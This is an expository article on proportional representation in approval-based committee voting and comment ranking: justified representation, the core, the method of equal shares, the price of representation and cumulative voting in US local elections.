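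The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, gives each voter the same budget and sets the price of a place at the total budget of one quota of voters. An alternative can be selected only if its approvers together have enough left to pay for it. They split the price equally, except that anyone who can't pay a full share pays whatever she has left. At each step, the method selects the affordable alternative with the smallest full share.

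This example profile has 12 voters and four places, so the quota is three voters. Each voter starts with 24 tokens, and filling a place takes 72.

| Voters | Approve |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | A, B, C, D |
| 7 | A |
| 8 | A, E |
| 9 to 11 | E |
| 12 | F |

In the first round, A's eight approvers would pay 9 tokens each. B, C and D each have six approvers, who would pay 12 tokens each, and E's four approvers would pay 18 each, so the rule selects A. In the second round, B, C and D would still cost 12 tokens per approver. E now costs more, because voter 8 has only 15 tokens left and E's other three approvers would have to pay 19 each. The rule breaks the tie between B, C and D in favour of B.

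| Round | Buys | Payments | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 each from voters 1 to 8 | 15 each for 1 to 8; 24 each for 9 to 12 |
| 2 | B | 12 each from voters 1 to 6 | 3 each for 1 to 6; 15 each for 7 and 8; 24 each for 9 to 12 |
| 3 | E | 15 from voter 8; 19 each from 9 to 11 | 3 each for 1 to 6; 15 for 7; 0 for 8; 5 each for 9 to 11; 24 for 12 |

In the third round, the first six voters have 18 tokens between them, far too few to buy C or D, so the rule selects E. Approval voting would have chosen A, B, C and D and left voters 9 to 11 with none of the options they approve, although they make up a full quota and agree on E.

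The rule then stops with one place empty. The voters still have 72 tokens in total, the price of a place, but no alternative has approvers who together hold that much. In practice the method needs a way to fill the remaining places, such as raising everyone's budget until the committee is full or applying Phragmén's rule with the leftover balances.

The method of equal shares also satisfies EJR+. Suppose $\ell$ quotas of people approve an alternative $c$ that was not selected. Split among them, $c$ costs each person at most $1/\ell$ of a budget. While they all have that much left, the rule never charges any of them more than that for another alternative, because it would buy $c$ first. If everyone in the group had fewer than $\ell$ purchases, each would have spent at most $(\ell-1)/\ell$ of her budget, so the group could still afford $c$ and the rule would not have finished.

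| Rule | Strongest of the four conditions it always satisfies | Fast to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | none, with three or more places | yes |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | JR | yes |
| Phragmén's rule | proportional JR | yes |
| Proportional approval voting | EJR+ | no |
| Method of equal shares | EJR+ | yes |

A committee is Pareto optimal if no other committee would give somebody more approved alternatives and nobody fewer. Dong (2026) proved in *Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* that finding a committee with both this property and JR is NP-hard. So unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, any fast rule that guarantees JR must sometimes choose a committee that isn't Pareto optimal.

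### When one member is enough

Suppose that one member of M approves one of the ten statements like x as well as z. The page with all ten of those statements now satisfies JR, because she approves something on it and the other nine members, who approve nothing on it, are one short of a quota. The stronger versions of JR don't help because M is too small for them.

It would be better to guarantee every member of a group an alternative they approve, but no rule can always do so. Aziz and colleagues show this with nine voters, three places and four alternatives. Three voters, exactly a quota, approve each alternative, and at least one of them approves nothing else. Satisfying every member would therefore take all four alternatives, but there are only three places.

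In this example, the rules give M more than they guarantee. Under proportional approval voting, replacing one of the other nine statements with z still takes 9 points from the 90 people, but it adds 9.5 points for M, one for each of the nine unrepresented members and half a point for the tenth. Phragmén's rule also gives z the last place. The method of equal shares leaves that place open because M's budget is about 1% below the price, and either supplement then gives the place to z. Running one of these rules therefore protects M better than only checking the page for JR.

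*Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) shows that proportional approval voting gives larger groups a guarantee about averages. If $\ell$ quotas of people approve an alternative that is not on the committee, they approve more than $\ell - 1$ committee members on average. For example, if 20 people, or two quotas, approve a statement that is not on the ten-place page, they approve more than one of the page's statements on average. One person's approvals couldn't produce that average alone, because she would have to approve more than 20 statements and the page has only ten.

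### Minorities without a shared statement

JR has a harder time when M's members want much the same thing but don't approve the same statement. Suppose z exists in two wordings, and five members approve each. Neither set of five is a quota, so M has no claim, and this time the rules don't help M. Under proportional approval voting, including either wording would gain 5 points and lose 9.

Whether this is a fault in JR depends on what the two wordings mean. If they are near-duplicates, the fault is in the list, and merging them or showing each to the people who approved the other would restore M's claim. If they express different views, M is two groups of five, and one place would satisfy only half of it. Similarly, in a party-list election, two parties with 5% each may both miss a seat that one party with 10% would win.

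The same difficulty affects larger groups, where it is easier to call unfair. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, scaled up to 100 people and ten places, 15 people approve e and f, 15 approve e and g, and 70 approve nine other statements. Proportional approval voting chooses e and the nine others. The 70 make up seven quotas and get nine places, while the 30 make up three quotas and get one. This result satisfies EJR+, because the only statement that all 30 share is e, which is on the page. Yet if the 30 could fill three places themselves, they would choose e, f and g, and each would have two approved statements instead of one.

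### The core

A committee is in the core if no group can make a complaint of this kind. Formally, a group $S$ blocks $W$ if there is a set $T$ of alternatives such that

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}\,|T| \quad \text{and} \quad |A_i \cap T| > |A_i \cap W| \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

The group must be large enough to deserve as many places as $T$ would take up, and every member must approve more of $T$ than of $W$. The members need not have anything in common. In the example, a page with e, f, g and seven of the other nine statements is in the core, and the method of equal shares chooses such a page. In other elections, that method and every other rule described so far can choose a page outside the core.

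This core differs from the proportional veto core, in which a coalition blocks an outcome by vetoing alternatives. Here, a coalition objects by proposing a different way to fill its share of the committee. Moving from JR to the core makes no difference for M, because ten people deserve one place and Aziz and colleagues prove that JR already rules out every objection from a group of that size.

Aziz and colleagues asked whether a committee in the core always exists, and the question stayed open for about ten years. Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that one exists whenever there are at most eight places or at most 15 candidates. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types*. In September 2026 they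 announced a proof for all approval elections in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, along with a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a committee.

Their proof goes back to payments. Each voter has a budget of 1, spends part of it on committee members she approves, and keeps the rest in reserve. Becker and colleagues look for a committee and a set of payments that meet three requirements:

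- No voter pays more for any one member than she keeps in reserve.
- No member receives more than one quota in total.
- The people who approve any missing alternative hold less than one quota in reserve between them.

If such payments exist, no group can block. Suppose a group $S$ wanted $T$ instead of the committee. Let each person in $S$ pay what she already pays for approved alternatives that are in both $T$ and the committee, and her whole reserve for each approved alternative that is new in $T$. She gains more approved alternatives than she loses, and her reserve is at least as large as any payment she has stopped making, so she pays at least 1 in total. The group therefore pays at least $|S|$. But each alternative in $T$ receives at most a quota, and each new one receives less, so the payments total less than $|T|$ quotas and $S$ is too small to claim $|T|$ places.

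Proportional approval voting goes wrong in the example with e, f and g because it behaves as if voters split their budgets evenly between their reserve and the members they approve. The 30 people each spend half a budget on e, for a total of 15, though the quota is only 10. If they spent 10 in total, each would keep two-thirds of a budget, and the 15 of them who approve f would have a full quota in reserve, so f would have to be on the page. The new rule spreads each voter's budget as evenly as it can without spending more than a quota on any member. The algorithm swaps one alternative at a time until no swap improves the result by much.

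The paper is a preprint, and *Exact Sizewise Least Cores for Candidate-Disjoint Approval Chains* (2026), which appeared a month later, still describes the general question as open. But there is good reason to trust the result, because the existence theorem for the quota n/k has been formally checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. Becker and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session, and that they then verified and rewrote the argument.

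The committees that the algorithm finds also satisfy EJR+. *Best-of-Both Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (2026) notes that neither EJR+ nor the core implies the other, so this is an additional guarantee. A weaker condition called full JR would also have caught the problem in the example. It requires that if a group of $\ell$ quotas of people can name $\ell$ alternatives such that each person approves at least $\beta$ of them, then at least one person in the group approves at least $\beta$ members of the committee. According to Becker and colleagues, two papers independently gave polynomial-time algorithms for full JR in 2026.

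### Statements that M wants removed

All these conditions, including the core, depend only on what people approve. Putting z on the ten-place page leaves nine statements that M rejects, and an approval ballot doesn't show whether M finds them dull or insulting. M has little to complain about if they are merely dull. But if they are insulting, having a tenth of the page does little to make up for them, and no version of JR gives M grounds to have even one of them removed.

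JR can also require a page to include a statement that most people find offensive. If ten of the 100 people approve only one statement, the same one for all ten, and the other 90 find it offensive, a page with ten places must still include it. To prevent this, a platform has to remove the statement from the list beforehand, which leaves the decision to its moderators.

Some platforms already collect votes against statements, so they may have the information needed for a different rule. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies elections in which voters can oppose candidates as well as approve them. One of its two approaches gives approvals and disapprovals separate fairness guarantees, and the paper adapts Phragmén's rule, proportional approval voting and the method of equal shares to these ballots. M would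 then have a claim against x as well as a claim to z, provided the platform treats "disagree" as more than the absence of "agree".

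## Representation guarantees in comment ranking and their price

A page that must satisfy JR sometimes has to drop a high-scoring comment to make room for one with a lower score. Revel and colleagues study how much this costs. In their setting, a platform picks the $k$ comments with the highest total score among all sets of $k$ that satisfy JR. The score can be a bridging score, a count of approvals or the output of a text classifier. The price of justified representation is

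$$P = \frac{\max_{S} f(S)}{\max_{S \text{ satisfies JR}} f(S)},$$

where $S$ ranges over sets of $k$ comments and $f(S)$ is the sum of their scores. If the price is 1, JR costs nothing. If it is 2, the best page that satisfies JR has half the score of the best page overall.

On the ten-place page from the running example, each statement like x has a minimum approval rate of 0.9, so ten of them score 9.0. Replacing one with z, which scores 0.1, lowers the total to 8.2, a price of about 1.10. If y is on the list, the page can include it instead of z, because everyone in M approves it, and the total is then 8.9, a price of about 1.01. Satisfying M's claim therefore lowers the score by about 1% when a popular compromise exists and by about 9% when only M's own statement satisfies the claim.

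### How high the price can go

Suppose the score is the total number of approvals for the ten statements selected. Thirty of 100 people approve the same ten statements, and the other 70 form seven groups of ten, each with one statement that only its members approve. Without JR, the 30 people's statements fill all ten places, for 300 approvals. With JR, each of the seven groups gets a place for its statement and the 30 people's statements keep three, for 70 + 90 = 160 approvals. The price is 300/160, or about 1.9.

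Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron found elections in which the price is at least $\sqrt{k}/2$. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues prove in *The Price of Justified Representation* (2021) that it can't be much higher for large committees. Their proof uses a two-stage version of the greedy Chamberlin–Courant rule. The first stage runs the usual rule as long as the next statement reaches a full quota of people who approve none of the statements already chosen. The second fills the remaining places with the statements that have the most approvals.

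If the first stage leaves about $2\sqrt{k}$ places free, the page includes the $2\sqrt{k}$ most approved statements, which together have at least $2/\sqrt{k}$ of the best possible total. If it leaves fewer, nearly every place went to a statement that reached a quota of people whom no earlier statement had reached. In that case, the most approved statement can't have had very many supporters, or too few people would have been left for the others, so the best possible total is also limited.

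*Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) shows that some committees with stronger proportionality guarantees lose no more than this order of magnitude in total approvals.

It's debatable whether this loss makes the page worse. In the example, the 300 approvals all come from 30 people, who approve everything on the page while the other 70 approve nothing. With JR, everyone approves at least one statement. If the score counted the people who approve something on the page, requiring JR would never lower the best possible score (a price of 1), because there is always a page that reaches the most people possible and satisfies JR. Elkind and colleagues also prove that a large enough committee can satisfy JR, stay within a factor of about $\sqrt{k}/2$ of the best total and still reach nearly three-quarters as many people as any committee could. In their tests on synthetic elections, the compromise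 was much better than these bounds guarantee.

For a bridging score based on minimum approval, the price can be as high as $k$. Suppose the two clusters have 55 and 45 people, and M again has five members in each. M approves ten statements that nobody else likes. The other 90 people form nine groups of ten, each within one cluster and with its own statement. M's statements have a minimum approval rate of 5/55. The other nine statements score zero because nobody in one of the clusters approves them. Bridging gives M the whole page, while JR gives it one place, which cuts the score to a tenth.

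Revel and colleagues prove that the price can't exceed $k$ for any score that is zero when nobody approves a comment. At least one page that satisfies JR includes the top-scoring comment, and $k$ comments can't score more than $k$ times as much as that one. The price of ten in this example is less alarming than it sounds, because the page that JR replaces has a low bridging score and leaves 90 of the 100 people with nothing they approve.

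The price has no upper limit when a text classifier scores the comments. If ten groups of ten people each approve only one comment, JR requires all ten of those comments. A classifier that scores comments for politeness or reasoning doesn't use the votes, so it may give these ten a score of 0.001 each and ten others 0.9 each, which makes the price 900.

*Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting with Candidate Qualities* (2026) considers a case in between, where both approvals and a quality score count. Ordinary JR can then lower the value of the outcome by a factor close to $k$, because it can force nearly every place to go to a low-quality candidate. The paper proposes versions of JR that account for quality and reduce the worst-case loss to the order of $\sqrt{k}$, times a factor that depends on the quality scores.

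### When opinions fall into a few groups

All these bad cases need many separate groups, each of which uses up a place. Suppose instead that everyone belongs to one of $g$ groups, with $g$ smaller than $k$, and each group has a comment that all its members approve. A page with those $g$ comments leaves nobody out, so it satisfies JR whatever else it contains. The platform can fill the other $k-g$ places with the highest-scoring comments, which have at least a share $(k-g)/k$ of the best possible total. Revel and colleagues conclude that the price is at most

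$$\frac{k}{k-g}$$

for any score, even a text classifier.

| Groups | 8 places | 10 places | 20 places | 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

The running example has two such groups, M and the other 90 people, so the bound is 1.25. The bound allows for two places going to comments that score nothing. The actual price is 1.10 because x, which represents the other 90 people, already has the top score, so only z lowers the total. The two sides of the dominant divide don't qualify as groups here, since neither side has a statement that all 50 of its members approve.

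Real groups are rarely unanimous either, so Revel and colleagues also analyse a model in which each group has a central ranking of the comments, members deviate from it at random, and everyone approves a fixed number of comments at the top of their own ranking. The parameter $\phi$ controls how much members deviate, from 0, where everyone in a group has the same ranking, to 1, where the rankings are completely random. In this model, the page may need several comments from each group's central ranking to reach nearly everyone.

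With two groups, 100 comments, ten places and 25 approvals per person, their formula guarantees with 95% probability that the price is at most 1.25 when $\phi$ is 0.8 and 2.5 when $\phi$ is 0.9. It gives no bound when $\phi$ is 0.95. In simulations with two groups whose central rankings were exact opposites, the average price stayed near 1 when members of each group mostly agreed and rose as they diverged. It fell again when the rankings were almost random, because few large sets of people then approved the same comment.

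### The Remesh experiment

Revel and colleagues tested JR on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, collected in two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024. Each session had about 300 participants from a representative sample of Americans. The participants answered ten questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Most questions received about 300 comments, and the researchers chose eight comments per question.

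They used three scores. The first was the total number of approvals, which they call engagement. The second was the lowest of the approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third was an average of seven attributes, such as curiosity, reasoning and respect, as scored by Perspective API, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. For each score, they compared the eight highest-scoring comments with a page chosen by the two-stage greedy rule, which first picks comments to satisfy JR and then fills the remaining places by score.

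| Score | Questions on which the top eight already satisfied JR | Participants with no approved comment, top eight | Same, greedy rule | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Minimum group approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | about 5% | 2% | 1.18 |

The average of 1.18 for Perspective API is probably an error, because the ten prices that Revel and colleagues list for it average 1.12. The greedy rule needed only two comments to satisfy JR on nine of the ten questions, and one comment on the other. The bound on the price for two groups and eight places is 1.33, so low prices are unsurprising.

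Even these prices overstate the true price of JR, because they are calculated from the greedy rule's selections. The greedy rule may replace some of the top eight comments even when they already satisfy JR and the true price is exactly 1. For Perspective API, the top eight satisfied JR on every question, so the true price was always 1. For the other two scores, counting the price as 1 wherever the top eight satisfied JR lowers the averages to at most about 1.03.

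By the same reasoning, the gain in representation isn't all due to JR. On the question of what makes a protest inappropriate, the eight comments with the highest minimum approval satisfied JR but left 10% of participants without a comment they approved. The greedy rule reduced this to zero, at a price of 1.11. Its first stage selects comments approved by as many not-yet-represented participants as possible, which is more than JR requires.

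In the test, bridging across left, centre and right often missed sizeable groups. On half the questions, at least an eighth of the participants approved the same comment but none of the top eight. The greedy rule improved representation in all three political groups on every question for the first two scores, although it never used anyone's political affiliation. But a minority as small as M is not guaranteed a place on a page of eight comments, where the quota is 12.5%.

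The votes are the experiment's main weakness. Remesh inferred most of them, and Revel and colleagues counted any estimated probability of agreement above 0.5 as an approval. They warn that these estimates may favour longer comments, which Perspective API's classifiers also tend to score highly, and that this may partly explain the API's surprising success.

Estimated votes are a particular risk for M. An algorithm that predicts a participant's votes from those of people who mostly vote like her may predict that a member of M approves x, because 45 of the 50 people in her cluster do. Once enough of M's members appear to approve something on the page, M loses its claim to z.

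The experiment also only rearranged old comments. Nobody saw the new pages, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stayed longer, replied more politely or felt better represented. Revel and colleagues call for live trials. They also note that a platform would have to decide whose approvals to count, for example those of all users or only of users who saw the post, and whether to treat a "like" as approval.

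### When most votes are missing

In a Polis conversation about ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, but the average participant voted on only 10.57 of them, about 5%. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a platform can still guarantee justified representation (JR) when each person votes on so few comments.

A platform can't tell from approval rates alone whether a page satisfies JR. Suppose a page has room for two comments, half the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. Each comment has 50% approval, but the page must include comment 1 to satisfy JR. The platform can discover this only if some people vote on at least two of the three comments. If the three are among hundreds, and the platform decides in advance which comments to show each person, it has to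 show people a large share of all possible pairs, and 197 comments make 19,306 pairs.

When the platform selects more comments, it may need people to vote on larger combinations of comments. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some committee sizes, any method that fixes its questions in advance needs a number of participants that grows at least as fast as the 11th power of the number of comments. Such methods are therefore impractical.

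Their alternative algorithm chooses the questions as the votes come in. It keeps a provisional page and shows each new participant every comment on it, plus a few others. It uses the answers to estimate how much each comment not on the page would add to the page's score under proportional approval voting, and swaps in the best one if the gain is large enough. It can stop once no comment would add as much as $1/k$ of a point per voter. The page then satisfies extended JR, because if a large group were underrepresented, some comment would add at least that much.

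The number of participants required now grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, but it is still too large to achieve in practice. For ten places, 197 comments, 20 votes per person and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 600 billion participants. Because the formula covers the worst possible pattern of votes, Halpern and colleagues also tested the approach on real conversations.

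The experiments used 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 participants and 31 to 1,719 comments, and selected pages of five, seven or ten comments. Each simulated participant voted on 20 comments. The experiments excluded comments that more than 60% of participants approved, because including one makes representation too easy to achieve. Each page received a score, and a score of at least 1 guarantees extended JR. At 0.75, a group must be a third larger than extended JR requires to be guaranteed the same representation.

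An improved version of the algorithm, which reuses earlier votes and shows promising comments more often, scored at least 1 in 83% of cases and at least 0.75 in all of them. The basic version often fell short. Plain approval voting scored below 1 in 38% of cases even though it had access to every vote.

They also combined votes from two Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. Approval voting scored 0.68, and about a quarter of the voters approved at most one of the ten comments it selected. When the proportional method had all the votes, this share was below 10%. The improved algorithm did nearly as well with 20 votes per person, less than 1% of the comments.

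These results are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as the Remesh experiment. To simulate a participant's answer to any question, Halpern and colleagues first had to fill in the missing Polis votes with a prediction algorithm. A live platform could ask people directly instead, but it would need to control which comments they see, and early voters would influence what later voters are asked. Late comments may also get too few votes for the guarantee to cover them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline.

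A more cautious approach is to check whether a page would satisfy JR however the missing votes turned out. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) proves that this check takes polynomial time. With data as sparse as Taiwan's, a page would rarely pass. If the platform showed comments at random, participants would have voted on an average of about 0.5 of the ten comments on a page, so most of them might approve none of the ten.

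### Writing a representative set

Sometimes nobody has written a comment that would represent a group. If M is split between two wordings of z, for example, a language model might be able to write a version that all ten people accept.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and Parkes, 2023) proposes a method for this, which is to prove that a procedure represents people fairly if it gets correct answers to certain questions, and to test how well a language model answers them. One question is how much a participant would agree with a given statement. The other is what new statement would suit a large enough part of a given group. To represent 100 people with five statements, the procedure gets a statement that suits a group of 20 as well as possible, sets those 20 aside, and repeats this with the others.

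The method was used to summarise opinions on abortion policy in five statements. In a trial with 100 representative US residents, 84 said that the statements represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a good result for five statements on such a divisive subject, but it measures overall satisfaction. The other 16 people are fewer than the quota of 20, and the guarantee would still hold if none of the statements represented a minority of that size.

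The guarantee also assumes that the model's answers are correct. If it wrongly predicts what M would accept, it may write a statement for M that M rejects. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), extends the theory to models whose answers are only approximately correct and to cases where the total length of the statements is limited. The paper's system is called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

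### Fairness at every point in a feed

Justified representation (JR) ignores the order of the ten comments on a page, but people read from the top and stop at different points. Suppose 40 of 100 people all approve the same four comments, and the other 60 approve the other six. A page with all ten satisfies JR even if the four comments come last. Anyone who reads only the first five then sees no comment that the 40 people approve.

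Skowron, Lackner and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Rankings*, require fairness at every cut-off. If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the voters and its members all approve the same $\lambda$ alternatives, its justifiable demand in the first $k$ places is

$$\min(\lfloor \alpha k \rfloor, \lambda),$$

where $\lfloor \alpha k \rfloor$ is its proportional share rounded down. The 40 people can demand one of the first three places and two of the first five. M can demand one of the first ten, and two of the first 20 if its members share a second statement.

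Skowron and colleagues compare this demand with how many alternatives in those places the group's members approve on average. This is stricter than JR, which is satisfied if a single member approves something, and in some elections no ranking meets every group's demand. In their example, six voters approve {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c}, {c} and {a, c}. Whichever two alternatives come first, the three supporters of the remaining one make up half the voters and can demand one of the two places. But one of the three approves neither of the top two alternatives and the other two approve one each, for an average of two-thirds. Deciding whether an election has a ranking that meets every demand is NP-hard.

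Plain JR is much easier to guarantee at every cut-off. A feed can list comments in the order the original greedy Chamberlin–Courant rule picks them. The proof that the rule satisfies JR works for any number of picks, so it applies wherever a reader stops.

For the stricter measure, Skowron and colleagues prove how far down a ranking a group might have to read before its members approve a given number of alternatives on average. They studied ranking by approvals, Phragmén's rule, Thiele's method of picking one alternative at a time, and a variant of Thiele's method in which each further approved alternative counts half as much as the one before. For a group of 10%, their results give these positions:

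| Ranking rule | Average of one approved alternative by place | Average of two by place |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 10 | 20 |
| Approvals | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| Phragmén's rule | 510 | 1,010 |
| Thiele's method | 800 | 1,800 |
| Thiele's method with halving | 40 | 80 |

Ranking by approvals guarantees nothing to any group smaller than half the voters. The guarantees for Phragmén's rule and Thiele's method are too weak to help anyone reading a feed, but both usually do far better than they guarantee. In the running example, each places z ninth or tenth, depending on how it breaks a tie. The version with halving places z fifth, well above its proportional position, because the 90 people's support for another statement like x shrinks quickly.

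Skowron and colleagues also tested the rules on 315,500 elections, most of them synthetic. A rule failed if some group got less than its justifiable demand. Among 346 real-world datasets, ranking by approvals failed in 9.8%, Phragmén's rule in 6.0%, Thiele's method in 5.0%, its halving version in 4.9% and the greedy Chamberlin–Courant rule in 42.6%. In synthetic elections where the voters formed two groups with identical ballots inside each group, ranking by approvals failed in 82.9%, the halving version in 12.1% and Thiele's method in none. Across all the data, the halving version sometimes gave groups as large as 88% of the voters less than their justifiable demand, but neither Phragmén's rule nor either version of Thiele's method ever gave a group less than half of it.

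All these rules rank by approvals alone, and Revel and colleagues say it isn't clear how to build a bridging score or a classifier into them. The running example is an easy case because a feed can show nine statements like x first and z tenth. This order satisfies JR at every cut-off up to ten and doesn't lower the bridging score for anyone who stops before the tenth comment.

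## Cumulative voting

Phragmén's rule and the method of equal shares use everyone's approval ballots to find groups like M. Cumulative voting leaves this to the groups themselves. Each voter gets as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate (known as plumping) or divide them among several. The candidates with the most votes win.

In ordinary at-large elections, a whole town or county fills several seats together. Voters usually get the same number of votes but can give only one to each candidate. The largest bloc can then take every seat. If 90 people back the same ten candidates, each of those candidates gets 90 votes, and M's favourite gets ten.

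### The threshold of exclusion

Suppose $n$ voters fill $S$ seats, and a share $p$ of them put all their votes on one candidate, who gets $pnS$ votes. To keep this candidate out, the other voters need $S$ candidates who do better. They have $(1-p)nS$ votes, so if they spread them evenly, each of their candidates gets $(1-p)n$. The group is sure of a seat if

$$pnS > (1-p)n, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{1}{S+1}.$$

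This fraction is the threshold of exclusion. Engstrom (2010), in *Cumulative and Limited Voting*, lists the worst-case assumptions behind it: the other voters use all their votes, give none to the group's candidate, support exactly as many candidates as there are seats, and divide their votes evenly among them. If any of these assumptions doesn't hold, a smaller group may win a seat.

The same reasoning applies to a group that wants $j$ seats. The group spreads its votes evenly over $j$ candidates. To deny it one of those seats, the other voters need $S-j+1$ candidates who each beat the weakest of the group's candidates. The group is sure of $j$ seats if its share exceeds $j/(S+1)$.

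| Seats filled at once | Share needed for one seat | Share needed for two seats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 18.2% |

### Ten places and ten votes each

On the ten-place page, M's ten members have ten votes each. If they all give all their votes to z, it gets 100. The other 90 people have 900 votes, which is too few to give ten other statements 100 each, so z is certain of a place.

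M has very little room for error. If it splits its votes between z and another statement, each gets 50 and both can lose. If only eight members vote, z gets 80, which isn't enough. If nine vote, z ties with the other ten statements at 90, and a random draw would leave it out one time in 11. Even if all ten vote, z loses if a single member gives one vote to each of the ten rival statements, because z then has 90 votes and each rival has 91.

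In practice, the 90 may not divide their votes so efficiently. If eight members of M vote, the 90 can defeat z only by giving each of ten statements more than 80 votes, so they can misplace at most 90 of their 900. People who have never heard of M have no reason to be so careful. If they all concentrate on nine favourites, a single vote could win the tenth place.

M's members have much less to do under justified representation (JR). They only have to approve z, and a rule that satisfies JR then finds the group from the ballots. They don't have to know that the others exist, guess how everyone else will vote or agree in advance on one statement. But the compromise y is enough to satisfy JR, whereas cumulative voting lets M insist on z itself. M then has no votes left for the other nine places.

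### Dividing each ballot evenly

Peoria, Illinois, uses a simpler ballot for its five at-large council seats. Voters mark up to five candidates, and the city divides five votes equally among them. Marking one candidate gives that person all five votes, and marking two gives each two and a half. IVN's *Cumulative Voting*, an article in favour of the rule, describes this "equal and even" ballot as easy to use and helpful to candidates who run as a team.

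In *Satisfaction Approval Voting*, Brams and Kilgour (2010) proposed a similar rule in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. Each voter has one point, divided equally among the candidates they approve, and the candidates with the highest totals win. JR can be applied to this rule because it uses ordinary approval ballots, but the rule doesn't satisfy JR, as this example with nine voters and two seats shows.

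| Voters | Approve | Points from each voter to each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | 1/3 |
| 2 | d | 1 |
| 2 | e | 1 |

Candidates a, b and c each get 5/3 points, while d and e each get 2 and win. The five voters who agree on a, b and c are a majority and exceed the quota of 4.5, but none of their three candidates wins. If they had marked only a and b, both candidates would have got 2.5 points each and won.

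The same thing can happen to M. Suppose all ten members approve both z and a second wording of it, and the other 90 people approve ten statements like x. The two wordings get 5 points each and the other ten statements get 9 each, so M loses its place. Under a JR rule, the extra approval would have made no difference, since all ten members still approve z. Anyone who wanted to keep M off the page could therefore post a good paraphrase of z and hope that M's members approve both.

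### Illinois

Illinois elected its House of Representatives by cumulative voting from 1870 to 1980, in districts with three seats. A party with more than a quarter of the votes in a district could secure one seat, so each party could win seats in areas that the other dominated.

Party leaders decided how many candidates to nominate and told supporters how to divide their votes. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) cites two studies of Illinois that found voters normally spread their votes equally over their party's nominees. The Public i, a community newspaper in Urbana, credits the system with a wider range of views within each party, more bipartisan policy, and more women and people of color in office. This is an advocate's assessment, and it doesn't separate the effects of the voting rule from those of other changes in Illinois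 over 110 years.

In 1980 Illinois voters approved the Cutback Amendment, which abolished cumulative voting and made the state House smaller. Abner Mikva, a former federal judge, later pointed out that the state could have had a smaller House and kept cumulative voting, with 39 districts of three members each. The vote is therefore weak evidence that voters disliked cumulative voting.

### Voting-rights settlements

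Most American governments that use the rule today adopted it because of lawsuits, or the threat of them, under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Where voting follows racial lines, at-large elections can leave a minority without any representative it prefers. The usual remedy is to draw a district in which the minority is a majority, but that requires its members to live close together. Engstrom, citing a list by the reform group FairVote, reported that 62 local bodies used cumulative voting in 2010.

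Chilton County, Alabama, is a close real-world parallel to M. In 1980 about 12% of its 30,610 residents were Black, and they lived throughout the county, so no reasonable district could have made them a majority. In 1988 a settlement created a seven-member county commission elected by cumulative voting. A group needs more than 12.5% of the voters to guarantee itself one of seven seats, slightly more than the Black share of the population. Bobby Agee, the clear favourite of Black voters, nevertheless won a seat. FairVote's *Cumulative Voting in an Alabama County* attributes his win largely to Black voters' ability to concentrate their votes on him.

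In *Dillard v. Chilton County Commission* (2006), Judge Myron Thompson held that higher-court precedent required him to cancel the settlement. Under those precedents, the Voting Rights Act doesn't authorise courts to enlarge a commission or impose cumulative voting, because courts have no objective standard for choosing that system over the many alternatives. The challengers had not shown that the rule weakened their votes. In 2009 the plaintiffs agreed to end the settlement if the court held that the system was now authorised, and the county still uses it.

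In 2024 Sheila Hall, the first Black commissioner since Agee, won a seat with well below the worst-case threshold of 12.5% of the vote. Each voter had seven votes, and the unofficial totals in Reeder (2024), in *Results & Coverage*, put her sixth of 11 candidates with 11,396 votes, or 8.84%. That was enough because the other votes were spread unevenly over ten candidates. As few as 1,628 people could have supplied her whole total by plumping. She finished 511 votes ahead of the first losing candidate, a margin that 73 people with seven votes each could have erased. The totals don't show how much Black voters or plumping contributed to her result.

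In Port Chester, New York, the number of seats filled at once mattered as much as voters' freedom to give all their votes to one candidate. The village used to elect its six trustees two at a time. The Department of Justice sued in 2006, when Latinos were an estimated 27.5% of voting-age citizens, and a federal court found that the system diluted their votes. The department wanted districts, but the village proposed cumulative voting for all six seats at once, and the court agreed. If cumulative voting had filled only two seats at a time, a group would have needed 33.3% of the voters to be sure of a seat, more than Latinos had alone. With six seats it needed 14.3%, and the Latino share was just short of the 28.6% needed to be sure of a second seat.

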